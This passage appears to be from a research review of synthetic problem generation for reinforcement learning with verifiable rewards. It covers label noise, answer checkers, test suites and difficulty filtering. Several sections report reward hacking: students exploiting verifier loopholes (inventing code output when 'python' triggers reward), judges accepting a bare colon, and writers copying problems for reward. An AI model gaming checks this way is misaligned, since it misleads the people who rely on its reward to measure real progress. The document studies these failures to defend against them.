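| SvS | 70.8 | 65.2 | 27.9 | 53.1 |

SvS raised pass@32 by 18.3 points on AIME 2024 and 22.8 points on AIME 2025 compared with RLVR. Each exam has 30 problems, so this means five to seven more problems solved per exam. The SvS-trained model also solved problems that the RLVR-trained model consistently failed over 1,024 attempts.

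The extra attempts at hard problems, without any new problems, gave 6.3 of the 8.5 points that SvS gained on average at pass@32. New problems made a bigger difference to pass@1, where the extra attempts alone did slightly worse than RLVR. Using easier seed problems removed the gain at pass@32.

The AIME scores are probably a little high for every method in the table, because Liang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on the two AIME exams. SvS did worse than RLVR on several benchmarks with other answer formats and on both halves of OlymMATH, another set of competition problems, where its pass@32 was 3.7 and 1.6 points lower.

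The overall gain is more convincing because it also appeared with a different training set. When the same model trained on MATH-12k, average pass@32 was 54.6% with SvS and 38.6% with RLVR, and scores improved on both halves of OlymMATH. On a wider mix of benchmarks with one attempt per problem, SvS beat RLVR by 2.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 2.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

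Practice in writing problems itself seems to help. In another run, the student trained on only a fifth of the problem-writing examples. It did about as well as full SvS on benchmarks with whole-number answers, but clearly worse on the others.

### SwS without a teacher

In SwS, Liang and colleagues report a 1.2-point average gain for the 14-billion-parameter student that did all the teacher's work, but that average uses only a single attempt at each problem on the two AIME exams. On that measure, both students scored 20.0% on both exams. Over 32 attempts per problem, which is far more reliable, the student with self-written problems scored 19.8% against the other student's 21.6% on AIME 2024, and 17.8% against 22.3% on AIME 2025. Using those figures in the average reduces the gain to 0.4 points.

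Liang and colleagues suggest that the original training set already suited AIME, which left less room for improvement. They also blame the self-written problems, many of which were too easy to train on. The share of suitable difficulty was 31%, compared with nearly 35% in the versions with a teacher. This difference is small, so the usable problems may have been too easy for AIME in other ways, such as needing fewer steps.

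The student also rated its own problems more generously than the usual judges rated the teacher's, calling more of them "perfect" or "acceptable" and fewer "bad". Liang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models favour their own output. However, one of the usual judges is the Llama model that wrote the teacher's problems, so those ratings also include some self-rating. The 14-billion-parameter student may just be a lenient judge. Having it rate the teacher's problems would show whether it favours its own.

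The student may also have thrown out good problems. If a problem is too hard, the student may rate it as unsolvable or fail to reach the same answer often enough to label it. SvS avoids the labelling difficulty by keeping the original problem's answer. This may be one reason it did better on AIME, although the two experiments used different models and training sets.

### Training the writer on majority votes

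SvS needs a correct answer for every seed. *TTSR* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement too. It trains a model on a test's questions while the model is taking the test, without using the correct answers. The model attempts each question 16 times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer.

The same model then acts as the teacher. It reads attempts that disagreed with the majority, describes the weakness behind them, and writes two new questions for each test question. A memory holds up to ten weaknesses and drops any that haven't appeared for three rounds. The three most persistent weaknesses go into a note at the start of the student's prompt.

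If a share *s* of the attempts at a new question agree with the majority answer, the writer earns

$$R = \max\big(0,\ 4s(1-s) - P\big)$$

where *P* is a penalty for similarity. The first term is 1 when half the attempts agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. The penalty averages how far the new question's similarity to the original and to the other new question exceeds 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can never be more than 0.25, so it does little to stop copying. If one of the two new questions repeats the original word for word and the other is quite different, the copy loses only 0.125.

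On Qwen3-8B-Base, TTSR raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 11.9 points, compared with 7.8 points from training on the test questions alone with majority-vote answers. The diagnosis seems to help the model write questions of suitable difficulty. On AIME 2025, only 8.3% of the original questions had between 20% and 80% of attempts agree with the majority answer. The share was 35.6% for new questions written without the diagnosis and 64.2% for those written with it.

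These scores aren't comparable with those of SvS because the model was tested on the same questions it trained on. A model that trained only on AIME 2025 also improved by 3.1 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which is some evidence of wider learning.

Majority voting creates a problem that more rounds won't fix. Suppose a student has one common wrong answer to a question. A majority of nine attempts is right 98% of the time if the student's true solve rate is 80%, 73% if it is 60%, and 27% if it is 40%. The writer's reward is highest for questions that split the student's attempts evenly, where the vote is least reliable. An ambiguous question with two plausible answers can earn the full reward. A question with no answer can also score well, since the first term of the reward is still 0.61 if only 3 of 16 guesses agree.

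A wrong majority answer also leads the teacher to treat correct attempts as failures and write questions for a weakness the student doesn't have.

R-Zero, one of the methods that He and colleagues compare with TTSR, starts without any problems and trains one model to write problems near the limit of what another can solve. It raised the same Qwen model's average by 5.2 points. A method like this should eventually stall if it relies on majority-vote answers, because the writer moves to harder problems as the solver improves, and the answers become less reliable as the problems get harder. Fixed seeds with known answers, as in SvS, at least keep some of the marks correct in every round.

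Freezing the writer would limit this drift, but it can also lower scores. When He and colleagues stopped updating TTSR's writer, scores fell by up to 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, which they attribute to questions that no longer matched the student's level. *OpenSIR* (2025), which also trains one model as both teacher and student, reports a similar decline with a fixed writer. The average solve rate on its new problems fell from 72% to 65%, against a target of 70%, which seems too small a change to explain much of the decline by itself. In the same experiments, the new problems became repetitive without a reward for diversity.

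### Rewarding the writer for the student's progress

A reward based on solve rates doesn't measure whether a problem teaches anything useful. The three rewards in the table are also highest at different solve rates. AZR, an earlier method that trains a model to write and solve its own programming tasks, gives the highest reward to problems that are barely solvable.

| Share of attempts marked correct | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | All |
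| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SvS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TTSR, before the penalty | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |
| AZR | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, propose a more direct reward in a method called SOAR. A teacher model writes a group of problems, a copy of the student trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the copy's improvement on a set of hard problems. The teacher gets no reward for problems that leak their answers unless training on them makes the student better at the hard ones. They test SOAR on mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, where SvS would have no seeds.

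The drawback is that every reward requires a training run. *CompassPlay* (2026) includes a reimplementation of SOAR in which each update of the writer took 16 such runs. The 256 new problems in an update shared only two to four different reward values, so the writer got little information about which problems had helped. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours. The reimplementation was run only once, by researchers with a competing method, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works. SOAR can also stall as GRPO does. If no group of problems improves the copy's score on the hard set, every group earns the same reward and the writer has nothing to learn from.

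*CompassPlay* estimates progress without the extra training runs. It computes how a small training step on the new problem's solution would change the student's parameters, and how a step on a set of reference solutions would change them. The writer's reward is the cosine similarity between the two changes, so it is higher when the two steps would move the parameters in more similar directions. A run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours.

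The experiments in *CompassPlay* give a rough idea of how much it matters whether the problem writer is trained. All three versions trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming tasks it wrote itself.

| Reward for writing | Coding | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| AZR's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

*Average accuracy (%). The first row comes from one run and the others from three.*

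The difficulty reward added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics, so a writer trained only for difficulty may be barely better than an untrained one. CompassPlay's lead over AZR on coding is much larger than the variation between runs. Its lead on mathematics is less certain, because its three runs differed from each other by about as much as the lead itself.

A reward for progress can still lead the writer to copy existing problems. In a second experiment, on proofs in Lean, the writer started from a theorem the student had already proved, and its proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to repeat the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were close copies, many with only the names changed. With a difficulty reward, copies fell below 1% by the 40th round, presumably because a theorem the student can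 already prove earns little for difficulty.

Multiplying the reward by one minus the word overlap with the original theorem reduced the copying, because an exact copy then earns nothing. SvS could easily use the same correction, and it would matter more there than in most methods. The seeds in SvS are problems that the student only sometimes solves, so a copy of one earns the full reward for difficulty.

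## Getting correct answers and adequate tests for new problems

A problem newly written by a teacher model has no known answer, unlike a failed problem from an existing collection. SvS avoids this by reusing the seed problem's answer. Most other pipelines ask a model to solve the new problem, but targeting the student's weaknesses makes those answers less reliable because models tend to be weak in the same areas. Liang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size on seven branches of mathematics, and the student's three worst branches (intermediate algebra, precalculus and geometry) were also the teacher's.

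### Majority voting on 500 problems with known answers

The usual way to label a new problem is by majority vote among the student's answers, as in TTSR, though SwS uses a teacher's answers instead. The test by Liang and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how much each labelling rule helps. In that test, a fairly weak teacher attempted 500 problems with known answers from MATH-500, eight times each.

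| Labelling rule | Accuracy of labels | Problems kept | Right labels | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single attempt | 80.6% | 500 | 403 | 97 |
| Most common answer | 85.4% | 500 | 427 | 73 |
| Most common answer, with over half the votes | 94.4% | 444 | 419 | 25 |
| The same, and the student agrees in at least a quarter of its rollouts | 97.5% | 407 | 397 | 10 |

Together, the two filters removed 63 of the 73 wrong labels and kept 10, but they also removed 30 right ones. The vote threshold dropped 56 problems, 48 of which had wrong labels. The student check dropped another 37, and 22 of those had right labels, but it uses student rollouts that a pipeline needs anyway to measure difficulty.

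Labels were less accurate for geometry problems. Plain majority voting got only 67.8% of the geometry labels right, and 5.1% of those that passed both filters were wrong, about twice the overall rate. A training set with extra geometry problems would therefore contain a higher percentage of wrong labels than the 2.5% in the table.

The test also overstates the teacher's accuracy, because the teacher is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had probably seen many of the problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which that model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Majority voting also gets less accurate as problems get harder. In another study they cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. SwS prompts its teacher for competition-level problems,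 so majority answers could often be wrong there too, although a stronger labelling model would do better.

The STAT-Syn rule of He and colleagues is looser, requiring only two matching solutions out of three. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer 70% of the time, one particular wrong answer 15% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. Under the two-out-of-three rule, about 7% of accepted labels would be wrong. Requiring more than half of eight attempts to match would cut that to about 0.4%. But extra votes don't help when the teacher's most common answer is wrong, and targeting tends to find such problems.

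### The errors that survive

A wrong label passes the student check only if the student gives the same wrong answer in at least a quarter of its rollouts. The ten wrong labels that passed are therefore mistakes that the teacher and student share.

Suppose the teacher labels the coat problem £50, when the correct answer is £48. If the student always answers £48, it never matches the label, and the pipeline drops the problem. If the student always answers £50, SwS drops the problem as too easy because the solve rate is above its 75% limit. But if the student answers £50 half the time and £48 the other half, the pipeline keeps the problem because its difficulty looks ideal. GRPO then rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one, which the student is just beginning to learn.

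The upper limit can also raise the share of wrong labels, because it mostly removes easy problems with correct labels. The 500-problem check applied only the lower limit. If the upper limit removed 250 of the 397 correctly labelled problems and none of the 10 wrongly labelled ones, the error rate would rise from 2.5% to 6.4%.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label "active" if the student can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. An inactive label only wastes rollouts, while an active one teaches the student the wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of each kind.

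| Share of labels that are wrong | Inactive: mathematics | Active: mathematics | Inactive: other subjects | Active: other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

*Average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks and three others. Before training, the averages were 24.8 and 27.7.*

The student still improved a good deal with 90% inactive labels, learning from the about 80 problems that had correct answers, but with 90% active labels it ended up worse than before training. At 50%, this gap almost disappeared in mathematics, for no obvious reason, but remained wide in the other subjects.

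The experiment is harsher than most real pipelines because Yang and colleagues replaced each active label during training with a wrong answer the student had just given. The label therefore always rewarded a current error, whereas a stored wrong answer has no effect once the student stops producing it. The comparison still matters for SwS because the student check removes inactive labels and leaves active ones, so the remaining wrong labels are fewer but more harmful on average.

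### Problems that have no right answer

Every problem in MATH-500 has an answer, but a teacher that writes new problems can produce some that contradict themselves. Voting was not designed to detect those.

The two impossible geometry problems described earlier, from the paper by Liang and colleagues, both have stored answers. One problem asks for AD in a triangle where AB is 7, AC is 9, the angle at A is 60°, and D is the midpoint of BC, yet BD is 3 longer than DC. Its stored answer is 15/2. Ignoring the 3 gives √193/2, or about 6.95, while ignoring the word "midpoint" instead gives about 7.51. Neither reading gives exactly 15/2, and none of the student's attempts matched it.

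For the problem with a tangent through the incircle's centre, the stored answer is 2. The student occasionally matched it, presumably by guessing a small whole number.

SwS has three checks that could catch problems like these. Its quality raters look for unsolvable problems, the vote should split if attempts resolve the contradiction in different ways, and the difficulty filter requires a solve rate of at least 25%. This last filter would have removed both problems. But a pipeline that requires only one success in eight attempts, to get harder problems, would be much more likely to accept a lucky guess.

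A smaller contradiction can pass every filter. The quality raters rejected a problem that gave a triangle with angles of 60° at A and 90° at B and sides AB = 4 and BC = 7, and asked for the third angle and the area. With those angles and AB = 4, BC would have to be 4√3, or about 6.93. Liang and colleagues present this as an example of a problem with several questions and don't mention the contradiction. If it had asked only for the area, nearly every solver would have taken half of 4 × 7 and answered 14. The teacher and student would have agreed, and the problem would have passed the filters. Training on it would have done little damage, since the method is right.

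A few ill-posed problems can matter more than the labelling errors in the 500-problem test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new problems are ill-posed and the filters miss 20 of them. If the other 900 are filtered out and mislabelled at the same rates as MATH-500 problems, about 733 remain, 18 of them with wrong labels. The final set then has 38 bad problems out of 753, which doubles the error rate from about 2.5% to 5%.

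### Limits of answer checkers

A correct reference answer is useful only if the checker can compare the student's answer with it. Checkers have three gaps in coverage.

**Tasks that a pipeline leaves out.** A proof has no final answer to compare, a multi-part question has several, and an open question may have many good ones. SwS leaves out proofs and multi-part questions, as well as multiple-choice questions, where guessing weakens the check on the label. A student that guesses among four options has a 63% chance of matching the stored answer at least twice in eight attempts, even if that answer is wrong. A teacher can turn some proofs into questions with numerical answers, but these often don't test whether the student can prove the result. For example, a student can calculate that a £50 coat costs £48 after a 20% rise and then a 20% fall without being able to show that a rise followed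 by an equal percentage fall always lowers the price. Leaving these tasks out may also affect what the trained model can do.

For open questions, pipelines use a judging model with a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger ones. On science questions, the weak judge accepted 19.8% of what it should have rejected and rejected 4.4% of what it should have accepted. The criteria may also be wrong, and a better judge would not fix that.

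Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, according to Gupta and Joshi. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. The rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference.

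These errors also affect voting. Suppose a teacher solves a problem eight times and writes "1/2" three times, "0.5" twice and "2/3" three times. If the checker treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, no answer gets half the votes, so the pipeline drops a sound problem. If it treats them as equal, the right answer wins with five votes. SwS uses the Math-Verify checker for this reason.

One fix is to have a small model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that works this way, raises the trained student's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6% longer. How often TinyV accepts wrong answers is unknown.

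**A rule-based checker can also accept wrong answers.** *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes one that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, and never below that, because its tolerance grows with the size of the answer. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 may suit measurements, but not counting problems, where being off by one is a typical mistake. If the town in the earlier example had 2 million people, such a checker would accept anything within about 200 of the right answer.

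Judging models accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Some judging models approve a response that contains only a colon.

### Tests that miss faulty programs

For code, a set of tests replaces the reference answer. Suppose a new problem asks for a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and a student sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number.

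| Test | Right output | Student's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, −2, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 1 | 4 |

A teacher that writes only the first three tests will reward this program on every attempt. The fourth test exposes the fault, but only if its expected output is right. Teachers often get expected outputs by running their own solution. If that solution makes the same mistake, the expected output will be 4, and the test will reject correct programs and accept the faulty one.

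The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collect suggest that both failures are common, even in well-known benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Researchers who inspected such cases found that only about half of the programs were faulty, so the longer tests had errors too. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

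Asking a model to add the missing tests can make a test suite worse. In the same study of software repairs, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the correct fix.

A second model can also predict whether a program would pass, without running it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried this on MBPP with Qwen3 8B. The student's best score was 0.900 when they ran the tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They did only one run with each judge, but the small judge's result is far too low to be due to chance. Running tests also usually takes less compute than calling a large judge.

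Weak tests don't always harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an MBPP experiment in which weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. The student didn't learn to produce more of the programs that the tests wrongly accepted. The inflated reward would still mislead anyone who used it to judge progress or measure difficulty.

### How much label noise RLVR tolerates

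Studies of wrong labels and wrong marks seem to contradict each other.

| Study | Training tasks | Type of error | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plesner and colleagues | Short Python programs | All of a problem's marks reversed at random | Within 1 point of clean training at up to 20% noise, and 2.0 points lower at 30% |
| Zhu and Kang (2026) | Mathematics | The model's own wrong answers stored as references | 1.5 points lower at 10% noise, and 9.8 lower at 100% |
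| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of the problems | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |
| Rahman and colleagues (2026) | Mathematics, science and graph problems | Wrong labels on some of the problems | Depends on the model and subject |
| Egashira and colleagues (2026) | Decimal arithmetic | Random, or tied to features of the response | Anything from slower learning to collapse |

The result from Plesner and colleagues is the most reassuring, but it concerns an unusual kind of error. When noise hits a problem, it reverses the marks of every rollout at once, which changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

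$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the student still receives 60% of the usual signal, in the right direction. The noise is also redrawn each time a problem comes up, so a problem with reversed marks in one epoch will probably have correct marks in the next. Even so, the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the marks of individual rollouts was more damaging than reversing those of whole groups. At 10% noise, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.891.

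A wrong reference answer doesn't average out in this way. If the stored answer to the coat problem is £50, it is £50 in every epoch. The experiments in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, are therefore a better guide to synthetic data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers the model itself had produced, which are similar to the shared errors that SwS's student check misses.

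Zhu and Kang's work also helps explain an earlier claim that wrong labels do little harm. In the earlier study, a model trained on supposedly 100% wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on clean data on MATH-500. When they rechecked the data, they found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 9 points below clean training on MATH-500.

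The training reward did not show that the labels were wrong. It was much higher with wrong labels than with right ones, because the model already tended to produce those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half the labels wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

A student's tolerance of wrong labels also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that Qwen models could still learn mathematics and science from noisy rewards. Llama got worse in mathematics once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems, which are rarer in its training text. Tolerance in one subject is therefore weak evidence of tolerance in another. This matters for a targeted pipeline, which deals mainly with subjects where the student is weak.

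In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues distinguished random verifier errors from ones the student can exploit. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly, and deliberately made the verifier unreliable. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting right answers in a common format also delayed progress until the student learned to avoid that format.

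Accepting wrong answers was more serious. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the student learned to get close, and by about step 50 nearly all its wrong answers were earning the reward. Its accuracy then stopped improving well below the level of clean training. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the student learned to write code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The verifier's overall error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes, because a rare error can become common once the student learns to trigger it.

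A small number of scattered wrong labels probably does little harm to a pipeline like SwS. If the 1.5-point loss at 10% noise shrinks in proportion, 2.5% wrong labels would lower the score by about 0.4 points, which most evaluations couldn't detect. A loophole in the checker is more concerning, because it applies to every problem and the student model can learn to exploit it.

### Answers taken from real text

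Another way to get a correct answer is to hide a passage from a real document and make it the right option in a multiple-choice question. A language model writes the wrong options. GooseReason-0.7M contains 700,000 questions made this way. No model has to solve the problems, but only the right option is human-written, so a student model might learn to recognise human writing.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited the collection for this problem, using a classifier to pick out the real passages based on five surface features, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The classifier scored 0.562 over 315,499 options, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.58 in mathematics and science, and 0.416 in code, which is worse than guessing. Xin looked at ten code questions by hand and found that each wrong option was the real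 code with one small change, such as "<" in place of ">", so the options looked almost identical.

Xin then trained one Qwen3-1.7B student on the original questions and another on a version with reworded options. In the final test, both students answered questions with reworded options, then the same questions with one wrong option restored to its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the student trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other. Xin concludes that the first student had not learned to exploit the difference.

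The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each student trained once, for only 60 steps, and neither learned much. They scored 28.3% and 29.9% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%, and below 25% on the reworded ones. The difference between the two drops is about five questions out of 900. The test also doesn't quite match the suspected shortcut. A language model wrote the restored option, so a student that preferred human writing would have no clear reason to choose it. A better test would use a real but wrong passage as the tempting option. The finding about code is more useful because it shows how one dataset can contain very different kinds of questions under a single description.

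### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it works best | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a program | Calculations, counting and code | A program that solves a different problem from the one in the text |
| Prove the answer formally | Mathematics that translates well into Lean | A wrong translation, or contradictory conditions |
| Ask other models | Almost any problem with a short answer | Mistakes the models share |
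| Have people check a sample | Estimating how many labels are wrong | Most of the individual errors |

Running a program is the best first choice where it applies. A few lines of code can work out the coat's price or count the cases in a small combinatorics problem, and the result doesn't depend on a vote. For code problems, the equivalent is to check that a correct program passes the tests and several deliberately broken ones fail. A few bad test suites may cause most of the errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, repairing the 18 worst suites in MBPP removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. In another, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable code tasks for $3.60.

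Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only about the formal statement, and translating a problem into Lean can change its meaning. In one pipeline that translates answers and then proves them, 84.5% of the accepted answers are right. This was still good enough for training. Gupta and Joshi report that a student model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when Lean checked the majority answers it trained on, compared with 35.56 when it trained on the true answers.

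Contradictory problems need special care because any answer can be proved from a contradiction. In the impossible triangle, Lean could prove both that AD is 15/2 and that AD is 100. Trying to prove a second answer would reveal the contradiction, since a sound problem with one answer allows only one of the two proofs.

Independent solvers are the most general remedy, but they are less independent than they seem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judging models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Solvers' answers may be less correlated than judges' votes, but a second model from a different developer is still likely to add more information than another eight attempts by the first. Labels can also be corrected during training. Yang and colleagues replace a label with the student's majority answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more common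 over time. With half the labels wrong and active, this raised the mathematics average from 35.5% to 41.9%. With 90% wrong, the average reached only 25.1%, barely above the level before training.

People can't check all 40,000 problems, but they can estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 problems, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Finding 5 errors in 200 suggests a rate between about 1% and 6%. Human work needs checking too, as the database queries show. To correct those queries, Zhu and Kang had one person propose each correction and a second verify it, and they brought in a third when the two disagreed.

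Reviewers should use a random sample to measure the overall error rate, but choose problems deliberately to reduce it. In a study of training on majority votes, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. After measuring the error rate, reviewers should spend their remaining time on weak topics such as geometry and on problems where the solvers disagree.

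## Setting difficulty and mixing the new problems into training

A new problem with a correct answer is still useless for GRPO if the student always or never solves it. Lu and colleagues measured how common such problems are in a collection of about 78,000 mathematics problems, drawn mostly from widely used RLVR training sets. With eight attempts at each problem and a cap of 32,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b solved about 81.5% of the problems every time and never solved 6.3%. Roughly 88% of the collection would have produced no update, so a training step on 32 random problems would have contained about four useful ones.

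Training on the whole collection raised the model's average over eight benchmarks by 1.1 points. Training only on problems that the model sometimes solved, with at least one correct attempt within the 16,000-token training limit, raised the average by 5.8 points. That larger gain depended on the token limit in the test.

In a smaller but cleaner comparison, Lu and colleagues took 6,922 problems with the same spread of difficulty as the full collection and picked out the 862 that the model sometimes solved. After about one pass through each set, the model trained on the 862 did better. This is slightly puzzling, because the larger set contained the same 862 problems and the rest should have added almost nothing. One possible reason is that each training step on the larger set included only a few useful problems, which makes the updates noisier.

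Useless problems can also hold a student back if training penalises it for moving away from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 190 problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates because there was no reward signal.

Each new student model needs its own difficulty measurements, because 32.3% of problems changed category when Lu and colleagues switched models. Old labels can still be useful, since problems filtered for gpt-oss-120b also helped DeepSeek v4 Flash, but nobody tested whether problems filtered for DeepSeek v4 Flash would have helped it more.

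### What survives the SwS filters

The SwS experiment with a 32-billion-parameter student shows how many problems a pipeline may have to write to get enough at the right difficulty.

| Stage | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Original training set | 17,545 |
| Flagged as weaknesses | 1,905 |
| New candidates | 1,000,000 |
| Left after the quality check, which removed 78.35% | At most 216,500 |
| Solved in 25% to 75% of attempts | At most about 76,000 |
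| Used in training | 40,000 |

The two "at most" figures are calculated from percentages that Liang and colleagues report. They write that nearly 35% of all generated problems fell in the 25–75% band, but fewer than 217,000 of the million passed the quality check, so the 35% must refer to the problems that reached the difficulty check. The true counts are lower than the table's limits because other filters removed problems with unsuitable formats or inconsistent answers.

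Each flagged problem led to about 525 candidates, of which 21 were used in training. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters rated the candidates for quality, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model then answered each remaining candidate several times. Liang and colleagues don't report the total compute, but the student's share can be bounded. Measuring difficulty with eight attempts at each of 216,500 problems would take 1.7 million attempts. The second stage of training used 600 steps with 1,024 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, or 4.9 million attempts. Measuring difficulty therefore added at most about a third to the student's work in that stage, not counting the teachers' work.

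Some of these rejections look avoidable. Most of the rejected problems had long-winded descriptions, and some included lengthy hints or depended on physics. Reading a few hundred rejects and correcting the prompt used to write the problems would take far less effort than writing four bad problems for every good one.

SwS uses a reasoning model to label each problem before the student tries it. But if all eight of the student's attempts end in the same answer, they will be marked all right or all wrong whatever the label is, and GRPO can't use the problem. Running the student first would allow a pipeline to drop these problems without running the reasoning model on them.

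### How hard the new problems should be

Liang and colleagues tested three levels of difficulty with a 7-billion-parameter student. In each run, they added 40,000 synthetic problems to MATH-12k and trained for 200 steps, about four passes through the combined set.

| Added problems | Correct attempts out of 8 | Effect on benchmark scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 5–7 | Highest at first, then no further improvement |
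| Medium | 3–5 | Slower but more sustained improvement |
| Hard | 1–4 | The longest-lasting improvement |

Training on the easy problems gave better results at first, even on competition benchmarks, but the gains leveled off early. This is expected under GRPO, because a student that solves a problem six times in eight needs only a small improvement to solve it every time, and the problem then produces no further updates. The best difficulty may therefore depend on the length of the run. However, the difficulty levels overlap, and the main SwS run excluded problems with one success in eight, so the experiment doesn't show that the very hardest problems are worth including.

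Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, looked for the point where harder problems stop helping. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school-level problems, remeasuring difficulty as the model improved.

| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
| --- | --- |
| All problems, ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| Always 3–5 correct out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed before training | 65.2% |
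| In stages, up to 2–4 correct out of 8 | 65.9% |
| The same, then 100 more updates at 1–3 out of 8 | 64.1% |

Moving gradually to moderately hard problems beat staying at medium difficulty in all three runs. The comparison also put the staged runs at a disadvantage, because they chose their checkpoint (a saved version of the model) without looking at the test, while the first three rows report the best test score at any point. But in two of the three runs, the staged method beat the fixed easy-to-hard order by less than half a point, or about five test problems. Anyone who finds repeated measurement too complicated could sort the problems once and lose little.

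Larger batches might have avoided the drop in the last row. One pass through 7,473 problems took 7,473 updates, so each update apparently used a single problem, and the drop came after only about 100 hard problems.

Two other studies appear to disagree more sharply about whether hard problems help. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), students with 4 billion parameters or more gained most from the hardest part of a training set. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student did better without the two hardest levels of MATH. It solved 29.0% of level 4 test problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. Training on levels 1 to 3 took about 45% as many steps, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because training on a random subset of the same size gave worse results than training on the full set.

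Much of the disagreement probably comes from different meanings of "hard". A strong student may solve a problem from the hardest tenth of a collection a third of the time, while a weak student almost never solves it. When a student's solve rate is near zero, it also rises slowly, even if the student has some successes. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tracked a group of hard problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. The student's solve rate on them rose, but at about a third of the speed of another hard group and a ninth of the speed of the easy group.

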